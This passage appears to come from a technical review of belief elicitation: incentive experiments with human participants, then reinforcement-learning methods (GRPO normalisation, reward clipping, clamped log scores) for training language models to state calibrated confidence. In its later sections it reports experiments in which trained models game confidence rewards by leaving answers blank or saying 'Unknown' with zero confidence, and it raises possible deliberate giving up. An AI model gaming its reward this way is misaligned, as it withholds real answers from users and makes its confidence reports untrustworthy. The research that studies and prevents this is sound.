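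Some people may dislike having a much lower chance of winning if the computer picked one urn than if it picked the other. One participant explained in the exit survey that staying at 50–50 guaranteed a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn had been picked. The prize was the same size for every report, and participants' measured risk attitudes did not predict who would misreport, so this preference seems to differ from ordinary risk aversion, though it resembles it.

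Acting on such a preference costs very little. Participants were paid for one of the three reports in two of the ten rounds. If the computer chose at random, each report had a one in fifteen chance of counting, so a misreport of 0.1 cost half a cent on average. The temptation to misreport is also larger for near-certain beliefs. In an example from Danz and colleagues, a participant who believes 0.99 and reports 0.89 lowers her chance of winning from 99.99 to 98.79 percent if she is right, but raises it from 2 to 21 percent if she is wrong.

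Low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because the No-information group faced the same stakes and misreported half as often. But low stakes give participants little incentive to overcome a mistaken or cautious reading of the figures. A participant in the experiment with a single $50 prize would have given up 50 cents for the same misreport, about a hundred times as much. Nobody has shown whether larger stakes would remove the pull toward the center. An experimenter could test this by repeating the Information and No-information conditions with a larger prize.

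The favorable experiments are therefore compatible with this one, because they made a different comparison. Hossain and Okui, Erkal and colleagues, and Harrison and colleagues found that people given figures for lottery chances did better than people given figures for money. Danz and colleagues compared people who saw the lottery figures with people who saw none.

### How flattened reports mislead researchers

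In a 2007 study, Niederle and Vesterlund used reported beliefs to help explain why men chose to compete in a tournament more often than women who performed equally well. They found that this was partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study with 147 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and used the binarized rule to ask each student how likely they were to finish first, second, third or fourth in a group of four.

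When participants didn't see figures for the incentives, women gave themselves a 15-point lower chance of finishing first than men with the same performance did. When participants saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Seeing the figures pulled reports toward even odds, and it moved men's reports more because they had been further from even odds.

The difference changed the explanation for who entered the tournament. In the group without figures, accounting for confidence reduced the gender gap in entry from 26 to 15 points. In the group with figures, the gap barely changed, going from 36 to 38 points. A researcher with data only from the group with figures would have concluded that confidence did not help explain why men compete more.

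These estimates are imprecise because the two analyses included just 74 and 68 students. The students reported their beliefs after deciding whether to compete, so the difference between the initial gaps of 26 and 36 points must be due to chance. The loss of the confidence gap is more convincing because it matches the direction of the pull in the larger urn experiment. Danz and colleagues also reviewed papers that used the rule and found that about 70 percent had given participants figures for their incentives.

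### Other ways of asking

Danz and colleagues applied the same test to the ordinary quadratic rule with 120 participants online. Participants gave false reports 39.2 percent of the time when they had information about the incentives and 25.6 percent of the time when they did not. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives also increased false reports under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which Karni's mechanism resembles. Sun's participants spent as long on the task with the information as without it, and Sun attributes the increase to misunderstanding.

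Healy judged that presenting Karni's mechanism as a list of choices was safer in theory, and Danz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Holt and Smith in which a version of this method did better than its competitors. But the instructions for that version did not explain how each report would change the chance of winning, while the instructions for the quadratic rule included a table of payments. This difference in instructions could explain the advantage.

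Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honest reports. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) checked Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's 2022 results in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and found that they held up across different settings and tasks.

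These results don't show that experimenters should stop paying for beliefs. The No-information group was still playing for $8 and knew that honesty gave the best chance of winning it, so its results don't show how people answer unpaid questions. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid methods outperformed unpaid ones. Which method is most accurate may also depend on what people are asked to judge. In a review of methods for eliciting beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) caution that general statements about accuracy may be misleading because laboratory tasks involve many kinds of incomplete information.

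An experimenter can use the binarized rule without telling participants their chances of winning. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about giving no explanation at all, because experimental economics relies on participants knowing what their choices earn. As a compromise, they told the Description group that the computer would draw two random numbers, and that participants would win if the event happened and their report was above the smaller number, or if it didn't happen and their report was below the larger one. These two conditions produce exactly the chances of the binarized quadratic rule. False reports were about as rare as in the No-information group, and they showed no pull toward the center. A participant with enough skill could have worked out the chances from the instructions, but the results suggest that few did.

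Experimenters can also ask a simpler question. Niederle and Vesterlund paid participants $1 for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four, a question with no safe middle answer. Danz and colleagues note that a later study asking 263 people the same question again found men more confident than women. But someone who guesses first place could be 40 or 90 percent sure.

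## Training runs: dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation

When a model is trained on a proper score, dividing the rewards by their group's standard deviation before updating the model can push its forecasts almost to certainty. This step is part of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning and that many developers now use to train models to reason.

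### How GRPO turns scores into updates

For each prompt, GRPO works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically between 4 and 16.
2. The program scores every answer. In forecasting, all the answers face the same outcome, because the event either happened or it didn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation σ of the group's scores, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

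The result is the answer's advantage.

Two older methods subtract a baseline from the reward but skip the division by the standard deviation, which is the step that changes what the learner maximizes. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average score of the other answers in the group. Before dividing, GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, which is almost equivalent. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this subtraction gives (G − 1)/G times RLOO's advantage in a group of G answers, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

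### Why the division rewards exaggeration

Suppose an event happens in three cases out of four. Half of the answers in a group report the true probability, 0.75, and the other half report 0.95. The program uses the quadratic score.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for reporting 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.8125 |
| Score for reporting 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.0975 | 0.7725 |
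| Standard deviation of the group's scores | 0.03 | 0.17 | |
| Advantage of 0.95 before the division | +0.03 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| Advantage of 0.95 after the division | +1 | −1 | +0.50 |

The exaggerated answer usually wins by a little and otherwise loses by a lot. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small wins as large as the big losses, so only their frequency matters. This always happens in a group of two answers, because the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). So if an event is more likely than not, the higher of two reported probabilities has the higher average advantage.

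Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for larger groups and yes/no events. Ye and colleagues extended it to any number of outcomes. Let p_k be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's current answers would receive if k happened. As the group grows, the average update becomes the one that the original score would produce if the probabilities were

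p_k / (σ_k + ε), rescaled to add up to 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the outcome, so the true odds of 3 to 1 in the example become 3 × 0.17/0.03, or 17 to 1, and the learner's target is 0.94.

The target moves as the model learns. Suppose all the answers lie close to a common report r, with a small standard deviation s. Because a slight rise in the report changes the two payments in the fixed ratio 1 − r to r, the scores' standard deviations are about s(1 − r)G″(r) if the event happens and s·r·G″(r) if it doesn't. When ε is negligible, s and G″ cancel and leave

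target odds = [p/(1 − p)] × [r/(1 − r)].

The formula is the same for the quadratic score, the log score and every other smooth, strictly proper rule. In log odds, the target is logit p + logit r, where p is the true probability and r is the current report. A report is stable only if it equals its own target, which requires p to be 1/2. For any more likely event, the target is above the current report. If p is 0.75 and the reports cluster there, the target is 0.90. Once the reports reach 0.90, the target is 0.964, and after that 0.988. When p is 1/2, every report is its own target, so training does not push a mistaken report back toward 0.5.

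The same result appears in the advantages. Suppose an answer reports r_i, and the group's reports have mean m and standard deviation s. After the division, the answer's advantage is about (r_i − m)/s if the event happens and the negative of that if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the average advantage is about (2p − 1)(r_i − m)/s, and the improper linear score also has an average slope of 2p − 1. GRPO therefore turns any smooth proper score into something like the linear score once the answers are close together. This holds for groups of any size, so sampling more answers per question does not help.

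Early in training, the reports may still be far apart. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the group's rewards have the same standard deviation whether or not the event happens, and training pushes the reports toward the true probability. Bereket and Leskovec checked this numerically for a true probability of 0.7, the log score and groups of 1,000 reports. GRPO's average advantages were close to the correct ones when the reports were evenly spread. GRPO overrated higher reports when the reports clustered around 0.7, and overrated them even more when the reports clustered near 1. The pattern was the same with the Brier score.

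### A test with known probabilities

Bereket and Leskovec first trained a forecaster on invented data. They created 10,000 yes/no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes" between 0 and 1, and drew the answers from those probabilities. The forecaster was a table with one adjustable number for each combination of category and possible report. The reports ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, and the reward was the log score.

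They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts forecasts into ten bins and averages the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They also measured accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 0.5, and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not.

| Training method | ECE, invented data | AUROC, invented data | ECE, gene data | AUROC, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
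|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

With the division, the forecaster reported 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it, the most extreme reports allowed. Since the true probabilities were spread evenly, such a forecaster should have an ECE of about 0.24, and the measured value was 0.239. Without the division, the overconfidence almost disappeared. Accuracy on the invented data was 0.75 for every method, because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls, and the division doesn't change the side.

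Bereket and Leskovec also tested PPO's ratio clipping, which limits how far an update can change the probability of an answer. They repeated the runs with ten updates per batch of answers instead of one, using the usual clipping threshold of 0.2 and a much tighter one of 0.001. GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239, and the other methods' ECE was at most 0.008. The two thresholds gave the same ECE to three decimals, so ratio clipping did no visible harm, even when it affected many updates.

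### Predicting gene experiments

The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and laboratory data. In a CRISPR screen, biologists turn down one gene at a time and measure how the activity of other genes changes. The model read the names of one gene and 15 marker genes, then reported the chance, from 1 to 99 percent, that turning down the first gene would strongly affect the others. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so half of the answers were "yes", and tested the model on genes it had not seen in training. The model answered each prompt four times, and the reward was again the log score.

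GRPO's ECE was 0.292, compared with 0.036 without dividing by the group's standard deviation. A model that was right 67 percent of the time and always claimed 99 percent confidence would have an ECE of 0.32, so GRPO's model was close to claiming certainty on every question. All four methods used ratio clipping, and the three that did not divide by the standard deviation were well calibrated.

The choice of checkpoint may make GRPO look worse than it would in practice. Bereket and Leskovec tested the other methods at step 180, where their validation reward was highest. They tested GRPO at the same step to see what it converged to, although its validation reward had started falling early in training. An engineer who watched the validation reward would have stopped sooner and kept a less overconfident model.

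### An ablation on news forecasts

Ye and colleagues tested the division on their archive-searching forecaster, which uses a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. They trained and tested it on events from Polymarket, and many of the questions had more than two possible outcomes. They did four training runs, using the Brier score or the floored log score as the reward, each with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. Each group had 16 answers. At step 39 they scored 3,188 forecasts from each run, giving invalid ones the worst possible score.

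| Result at step 39 | Brier reward, divided | Brier reward, not divided | Log reward, divided | Log reward, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Invalid forecasts | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation worsened both scores under both rewards, and the effect grew as training went on. In the study's main results, the untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731 on these questions, and a forecaster who gave every option the same probability had 0.771. A model trained with the division therefore ended up worse than it started, and under the log reward it did no better than that forecaster.

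Invalid forecasts account for part of the gap under the Brier reward. Each has a loss of 2, and leaving them out narrows the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. They account for none of the gap under the log reward, so the two log-reward runs give cleaner evidence about the reported probabilities.

Ye and colleagues then compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.099 for the Brier reward and 0.114 for the log reward). They also split the Brier loss into a part for miscalibration, which they call reliability, and a part for how well the forecasts separate one case from another. Most of the added loss came from miscalibration. Models trained with the division were more confident and spread their probability over fewer outcomes.

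The formula's proof assumes a very large group of answers based on the same evidence, whereas the experiment used groups of 16, and each answer came from its own search of the archive. The confidence intervals account for which questions happened to be in the test, but not for how much a second training run would differ. But the result agrees with that of Bereket and Leskovec, who used a different model, task and code.

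### More than two outcomes

With several outcomes, dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation does not always cause overconfidence. Ye and colleagues show that it sharpens the target if the likelier outcomes always have the smaller standard deviations. Otherwise it can flatten the target or move probability from one outcome to another.

For example, suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's answers are close to these numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the second outcome and about 0.05 for the other two. Under the log score, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.10 if the first outcome happens, 0.03 if the second does and 0.26 if the third does. The target becomes 0.34, 0.61 and 0.05. The second outcome's probability doubles because the division magnifies the small differences between scores when that outcome happens.

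An engineer can't repair this by adjusting the scores before the division. Ye and colleagues point out that if a program multiplies all scores by ten whenever a particular outcome happens, the standard deviation also grows tenfold, and the advantages stay the same when ε is zero. Without the division, the same change would reward a very different report. Two scoring rules that reward different reports can therefore produce identical training, even when only one of them is proper. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar cancellation for right-or-wrong rewards and applies a multiplier after the division to avoid it.

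### Random 0/1 rewards

Random 0/1 rewards keep honesty optimal only if the later steps are fixed, but the divisor varies with the group's rewards. When a fraction c of a large group receives a 1, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(c(1 − c)). If the answers are close to r and the program makes a separate random draw for each, c is about S(r, 1) when the event happens and S(r, 0) when it doesn't, so the divisor still depends on the outcome.

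Bay and Yearick describe what GRPO maximizes with 0/1 rewards and large groups. Instead of c, training raises arcsin √c, a curve that is steepest near 0 and 1. For a forecaster with the quadratic score, the best report then maximizes

p arcsin √S(r, 1) + (1 − p) arcsin √S(r, 0),

and setting the slope to zero gives

r(2 − r)/(1 − r²) = [p/(1 − p)]².

The random rewards lead to a stable report, unlike the ordinary score, but the report is far from the true probability. A true probability of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.76, 0.75 becomes 0.94, and 0.9 becomes 0.994.

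Sharing one random draw among all the answers to a question removes the distortion for yes/no events. With two answers, the rewards differ only when the draw falls between their losses, and the probability of this equals the difference between their scores. After the division, the answer with the higher reward always has an advantage of 1 and the other has −1, so each answer's average advantage is exactly the difference between its average score and the other's. In a larger group, the draw splits the ranked reports at one point, and the sizes of the advantages depend only on where that point is. The outcome affects only their signs and the probability of each split. An answer's average advantage is therefore highest when it reports the true probability, whatever the other answers are.

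The drawback is that the model learns nothing from most groups. If the true probability is 0.75 and the answers run from 0.70 to 0.80, the rewards within a group differ in only 7.5 percent of groups. In the rest, every answer gets the same reward, so the advantages are all zero. The algebra shows which report is best, but not whether a model could learn it from so few useful groups.

### The case for dividing

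The division has a purpose in the tasks DeepSeek designed GRPO for. Bay and Yearick show that when a checker marks each answer to a math problem right or wrong, the size of the update is proportional to σ with the division and σ² without it. A problem the model solves 5 percent of the time has a σ of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for one it solves half the time. The update for the harder problem is therefore 44 percent as large as the update for the easier one with the division, but only 19 percent as large without it. The division gives more weight to very hard problems, and also to very easy ones. In a simulation with 6,000 problems and groups of eight, the average solve rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it.

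This reweighting does little harm in mathematics, because a correct answer is correct every time. It shifts effort between problems, but the model can still do best by solving all of them. A forecasting question can turn out either way, and dividing by the standard deviation weights one outcome of the same question against the other. This changes the best answer, and more training does not correct it.

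*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation as a way of adapting the update to the prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division helps when differences between rewards are reliable and hurts when the rewards are noisy and close together, because it magnifies the noise. Removing it improved both the quality and the variety of answers when another model supplied the rewards, and made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. Forecasters whose reports have nearly converged get rewards that are close together, so this argument is also a reason not to divide them, though the luck in a forecast's score is shared by the whole group rather than separate for each answer.

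### Leaving the division out, or softening it

The simplest remedy is to omit the division, as several groups that train forecasters already do. Ye and colleagues cite Chandak and co-authors' OpenForecaster (2025) and earlier work by Turtel and co-authors as examples. The variant is usually called Dr. GRPO, after a 2025 paper by Zichen Liu and co-authors, who removed the division because it gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

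Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, leave out the division for a reason specific to forecasting. They want the size of the learning signal to come from the scoring rule, not from whichever forecasts the model happened to sample. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 resolved news questions under five different proper scores. On 965 new questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.110 before training to between 0.043 and 0.095, depending on the score. Training without the division can therefore improve calibration on real events, but the study had no comparison run with the division, so it is unclear how much leaving it out contributed.

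An engineer can keep the size of updates steady by dividing rewards by a number that hardly depends on any one outcome. One option, which *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* includes in its comparisons, is a single standard deviation for all the answers in a batch of prompts. If a batch has 32 independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.75, and the model gives nearly the same report on all of them, the stable report is about 0.76. This small distortion occurs because each question's outcome still slightly changes the batch's standard deviation. It shrinks as the batch grows, much as the gain from hedging a skill score does.

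Raising ε also reduces the distortion. With the quadratic score and reports that have a standard deviation of 0.05, a true probability of 0.75 leads to a stable report of about 0.82 at ε = 0.1 and 0.76 at ε = 1. At Ye and colleagues' value of one millionth, the report is practically 1. But the scores in this example have a standard deviation below 0.1, so using an ε of 1 amounts to dividing by a constant, and the engineer might as well not divide.

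The division seems to be less harmful when a model states confidence in its own answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) kept the division for a separate confidence reward in mathematics, and the model's ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128 during training. In this task, a group contains both right and wrong answers, so it does not share a single outcome. The reward also compares each stated confidence partly with the share of the group that was correct, which varies much less than one answer's result. In a large group, the standard deviation of such rewards is about the same every time, so dividing by it changes little more than the learning rate.

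## Training runs: clipped, floored and reshaped confidence rewards

Engineers were clipping rewards years before they trained language models to state probabilities. The practice spread with agents that learn to play Atari games, and researchers have also tested what happens to these agents without it. Language models that rate their own answers add a complication, because they can raise their reward by changing the answer as well as the stated confidence.

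### Atari games with and without clipping

DQN, an agent that learns average returns, used the same training settings for every Atari game, although the games award points on very different scales. In *Pong* no single reward is larger than 1, while in *Ms. Pac-Man* eating one ghost can earn 1,600 points. DQN's designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games. Clipping made a ghost worth the same as a pellet, so the agent learned to score often, regardless of how many points it earned each time.

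Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues developed Pop-Art to avoid clipping rewards (*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016). The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on standardized values. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in points stay the same.

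Across 57 games, the typical size of an improved DQN's training updates varied more than a millionfold without reward clipping, so no single learning rate could suit every game. The range was almost ten-thousandfold with clipping and less than a hundredfold with Pop-Art.

After 200 million frames, the agent with Pop-Art scored at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was only 0.4 percent, but the mean was 34 percent because the Pop-Art agent scored much higher on some games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, for example, it learned to hunt ghosts. It did worse on others, including *Video Pinball* and *Star Gunner*. In *Time Pilot*, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that this is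 partly because both agents plan only a dozen or so seconds ahead. With such a short horizon, the clipped reward led to a higher score even though it was the wrong objective.

A forecaster is unlikely to benefit from an accident like this, since the honest report is itself the goal. But Pop-Art's rescaling should be harmless to a forecaster. In these experiments, its running standard deviation gave each new value a weight of about one ten-thousandth, so a single outcome barely changed the divisor. GRPO, by contrast, computes its divisor from a handful of answers that all share one outcome.

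Another way to shrink large rewards is to pass the learned values through an invertible function, such as h(s) = √(s + 1) − 1, and undo it whenever the program needs the original scale. A reward of 1,600 becomes 39 and a reward of 25 becomes 4.1, so the ghost stays more valuable than the pellet. Undoing h recovers the original values exactly when outcomes are certain, but when they are random, the network learns the average of the compressed rewards, and undoing h does not give the average reward. The learner then behaves like a risk-averse agent whose utility function is h. If its reward is a quadratic score from 0 to 1, its best report for a belief of 0.75 is about 0.72.

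### A clamped log score for confidence

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions. The reward was the log score, with the confidence divided by ten as the report r. The model generated each answer first, and they trained only the confidence that followed, so training gave the model no reason to change its answers.

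On the TriviaQA dataset, the model's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63 percent. AUROC, here the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A separate classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached a similar ECE of 0.019 but a lower AUROC of 0.82.

The gains were smaller for some other models. ECE fell from 0.533 to 0.148 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Google's Gemma 2. The trained Llama model's ECE also fell on medical exam questions it had not trained on, from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions its ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), but its AUROC did improve.

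To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, Bani-Harouni and colleagues limit the confidence r to between ε and 1 − ε, with ε = 0.001. However, their printed formula raises confidences below 0.001 and leaves high ones unchanged. It gives log max(r, ε) for a right answer and log min(1 − r, 1 − ε) for a wrong one, so it sets an upper limit on 1 − r instead of a lower one. If the model claims full confidence in a wrong answer, 1 − r is 0 and the reward is still minus infinity.

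The runs are very unlikely to have used that formula. The untrained model gave most of its answers a confidence of 8 or more and got over a third of them wrong, so it would soon have received an infinite penalty. The code presumably clamps the confidence at both ends, as the main text describes, which keeps the score proper. The obvious correction to the formula, changing "min" to "max" and 1 − ε to ε, would instead give the floored score, under which a model can gain by reporting false certainty.

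They also note that the clamp gives the same reward to all confidences within ε of 0, and likewise to all those within ε of 1, so the model cannot learn to distinguish confidences within either range. But they argue that this effect is negligible for a small ε. It should have no effect in their runs, because the model could only state multiples of 0.1. The coarse scale has a larger effect. A model that is 97 percent sure of its answer does best to say 9, because the program treats 10 as 99.9 percent. Saying 10 is better only above about 97.8 percent.

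After the clamp, the program rescales the reward to run from −1 to 1. Rescaling leaves the best confidence unchanged, unlike clipping to that range.

### When the model also chooses the answer

Unlike a forecaster, a model that rates its own answers can influence the probability p that it reports, because it chooses the answer. If it reports p honestly, its average score is G(p), the height of Savage's curve, which is highest at p = 0 and p = 1 under both the quadratic and the log score. The model can't easily make sure an answer is right, but it can make sure an answer is wrong by leaving it blank, and then get the maximum score by stating a confidence of 0.

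*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a bonus λ for a correct answer, so an honest model earns G(p) + λp on average. This average must rise with p for better answers to always earn more, so its slope, G′(p) + λ, must never be negative. For the quadratic score, G′(p) = 2p − 1 is never below −1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The average reward is then p², up to a constant, and always rises with p.

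For the log score, G′(p) is the log odds of p, which falls without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus can offset it for every p. With a bonus of λ = 1 and honestly reported confidence, an answer with a 25 percent chance of being right earns −0.31 on average, one with a 10 percent chance earns −0.23, and one that is certainly wrong earns 0. The model would therefore earn more by replacing its best guess with a worse one, unless the best guess has at least a 65 percent chance of being right.

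Clamping the confidence also fixes this, because it limits the slope. With ε = 0.001 the log odds never fall below −6.9, so a bonus of 6.9 is enough.

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction on an invented task in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to guess the next draw from a distribution over five options, after seeing between zero and five earlier draws. The model could also answer −1 with a confidence of 0. After training on the bonus plus the quadratic score, it guessed right 34 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. After training on the bonus plus the log score, it answered −1 with zero confidence on nearly every question. Its accuracy was 0, and its ECE was also 0 because its confidence matched its accuracy.

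They also trained the model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They sampled 32 answers per question and subtracted the group's average reward from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
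|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness + quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Correctness + log score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Quadratic score only | 0% | 0.00 | – |
| Quadratic score only, training just the confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |

Adding the quadratic score greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The same was true in mathematics, where ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 while accuracy stayed at about 73 percent. On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA with the quadratic score had an average ECE of 0.21, which is still large but lower than the untrained model's 0.40 and the 0.46 of the model trained only on correctness.

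Without any bonus, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, even though it had already been trained to be accurate. Training the model only on the part of the text that states the confidence, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do, prevented this.

The log score with a bonus lowered accuracy by only a few points, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign that the model was giving up on purpose. But every test question came with both necessary paragraphs, so the test would not have shown it if the model had learned to give up only when a paragraph was missing.

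### Averaging over quizzes

The bonus for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe every reward of this type with two functions of the stated confidence c, f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They prove that a smooth reward makes both honesty and effort optimal when it is proper and f(c) is never less than g(c).

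All such rewards, apart from a fixed payment for each result, come from a quiz that Kalai and co-authors proposed in 2026. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t), and no answer earns 0. Answering pays off on average exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Now imagine many quizzes with different values of t. A model that states a confidence of c enters its answer in every quiz with t below c and sits out the rest. If w(t) is the weight on each quiz, the rewards are

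f(c) = ∫ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt, both from t = 0 to c.

A model that overstates its confidence enters quizzes it should expect to lose, and one that understates it skips quizzes it should expect to win. The model gains nothing by giving up, because a certainly wrong answer never earns more than 0 and an honest attempt never averages less than 0.

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Weighting every quiz equally gives c for a right answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid.

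### Which rewards made models give up

Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 13 different rewards on two mathematics datasets (BigMath and DeepMath), on HotpotQA and on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. They left out the division by the group's standard deviation. The table gives accuracy for five of the rewards. The second column gives a threshold for the model's chance of being right. Below that threshold, the model gets more reward on average from a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence than from an honest attempt.

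| Reward | Giving up pays below | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, easy | The same, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness + quadratic score | never | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 1.3% | 31% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness + 2 × quadratic score | 50% | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
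| Correctness + log score | 65% | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

The two rewards with high thresholds reduced accuracy the most, as the theory predicts. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, doubling the weight of the quadratic score reduced the model's correct answers by 16 percent on easy questions, 45 percent on medium ones and 54 percent on hard ones. Near the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, it stopped attempting answers altogether under both rewards. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only the confidence, with no credit for correctness, accuracy fell below 0.1 percent on all four datasets.

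The threshold alone does not explain every result. Accuracy on hard BigMath questions was about 32 percent, well below both thresholds, yet it fell little or not at all. The model may never have tried giving up often enough to learn that doing so earned more reward. Accuracy also wouldn't fall if the model gave up only on questions it would have got wrong anyway, which may be common in mathematics if a model either can solve a problem or can't. Tan and colleagues leave open when models learn to give up.

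Tan and colleagues' log-score run is also harder to reconcile with that of Damani and colleagues, who found little harm on HotpotQA. On the version with paragraphs removed, Tan's model lost two thirds of its accuracy even on easy questions. On the original HotpotQA, its accuracy was 65 percent with the log score and 66 percent without it. Tan's model was less than half the size of Damani's, and the training settings also differed.

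The weight of 0.19 in the third row is 1/log 202, which makes better answers earn more whenever the chance of being right is above 1 in 203. Below that, honest attempts still earn slightly less as they improve. Tan and colleagues suggest closing this gap by clamping the confidence between 1/203 and 202/203. Right and wrong answers then earn the same amount at the lower limit, so the reward no longer favors the wrong one.

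### Proper rules that lean in one direction

Under every proper rule, honest reporting maximizes expected reward. Models don't always learn to report honestly, and the rule then influences whether they overstate or understate. Stating c when the true probability is p reduces expected reward by the integral of |t − p| × G″(t) between p and c. If G″ rises with t, overstating by a given amount reduces expected reward more than understating by the same amount.

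The quadratic score has a constant G″, so it penalizes overstatement and understatement of the same size equally. For a belief of 0.8, reporting either 0.7 or 0.9 lowers the expected score by 0.01. The hybrid has G″(t) = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. With the same belief, reporting 0.9 lowers the expected hybrid score by 0.039, while reporting 0.7 lowers it by 0.019. Tan and colleagues built further rules with G″ proportional to 1/(1 + kt), which penalize overstatement less than understatement, and to 1/(1 + k(1 − t)), which penalize it more. A larger k increases the asymmetry.

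Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on all four datasets, and two other small models on one or two of them. The results mostly followed the predicted order. Models trained only on correctness were the most overconfident. With k = 1,000, a rule that penalized overstated confidence only lightly, the Qwen model was only slightly less overconfident on BigMath. On that dataset, the quadratic score and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models. One combination of model and dataset did not follow the predicted order, which they attribute to many answers in an invalid format.

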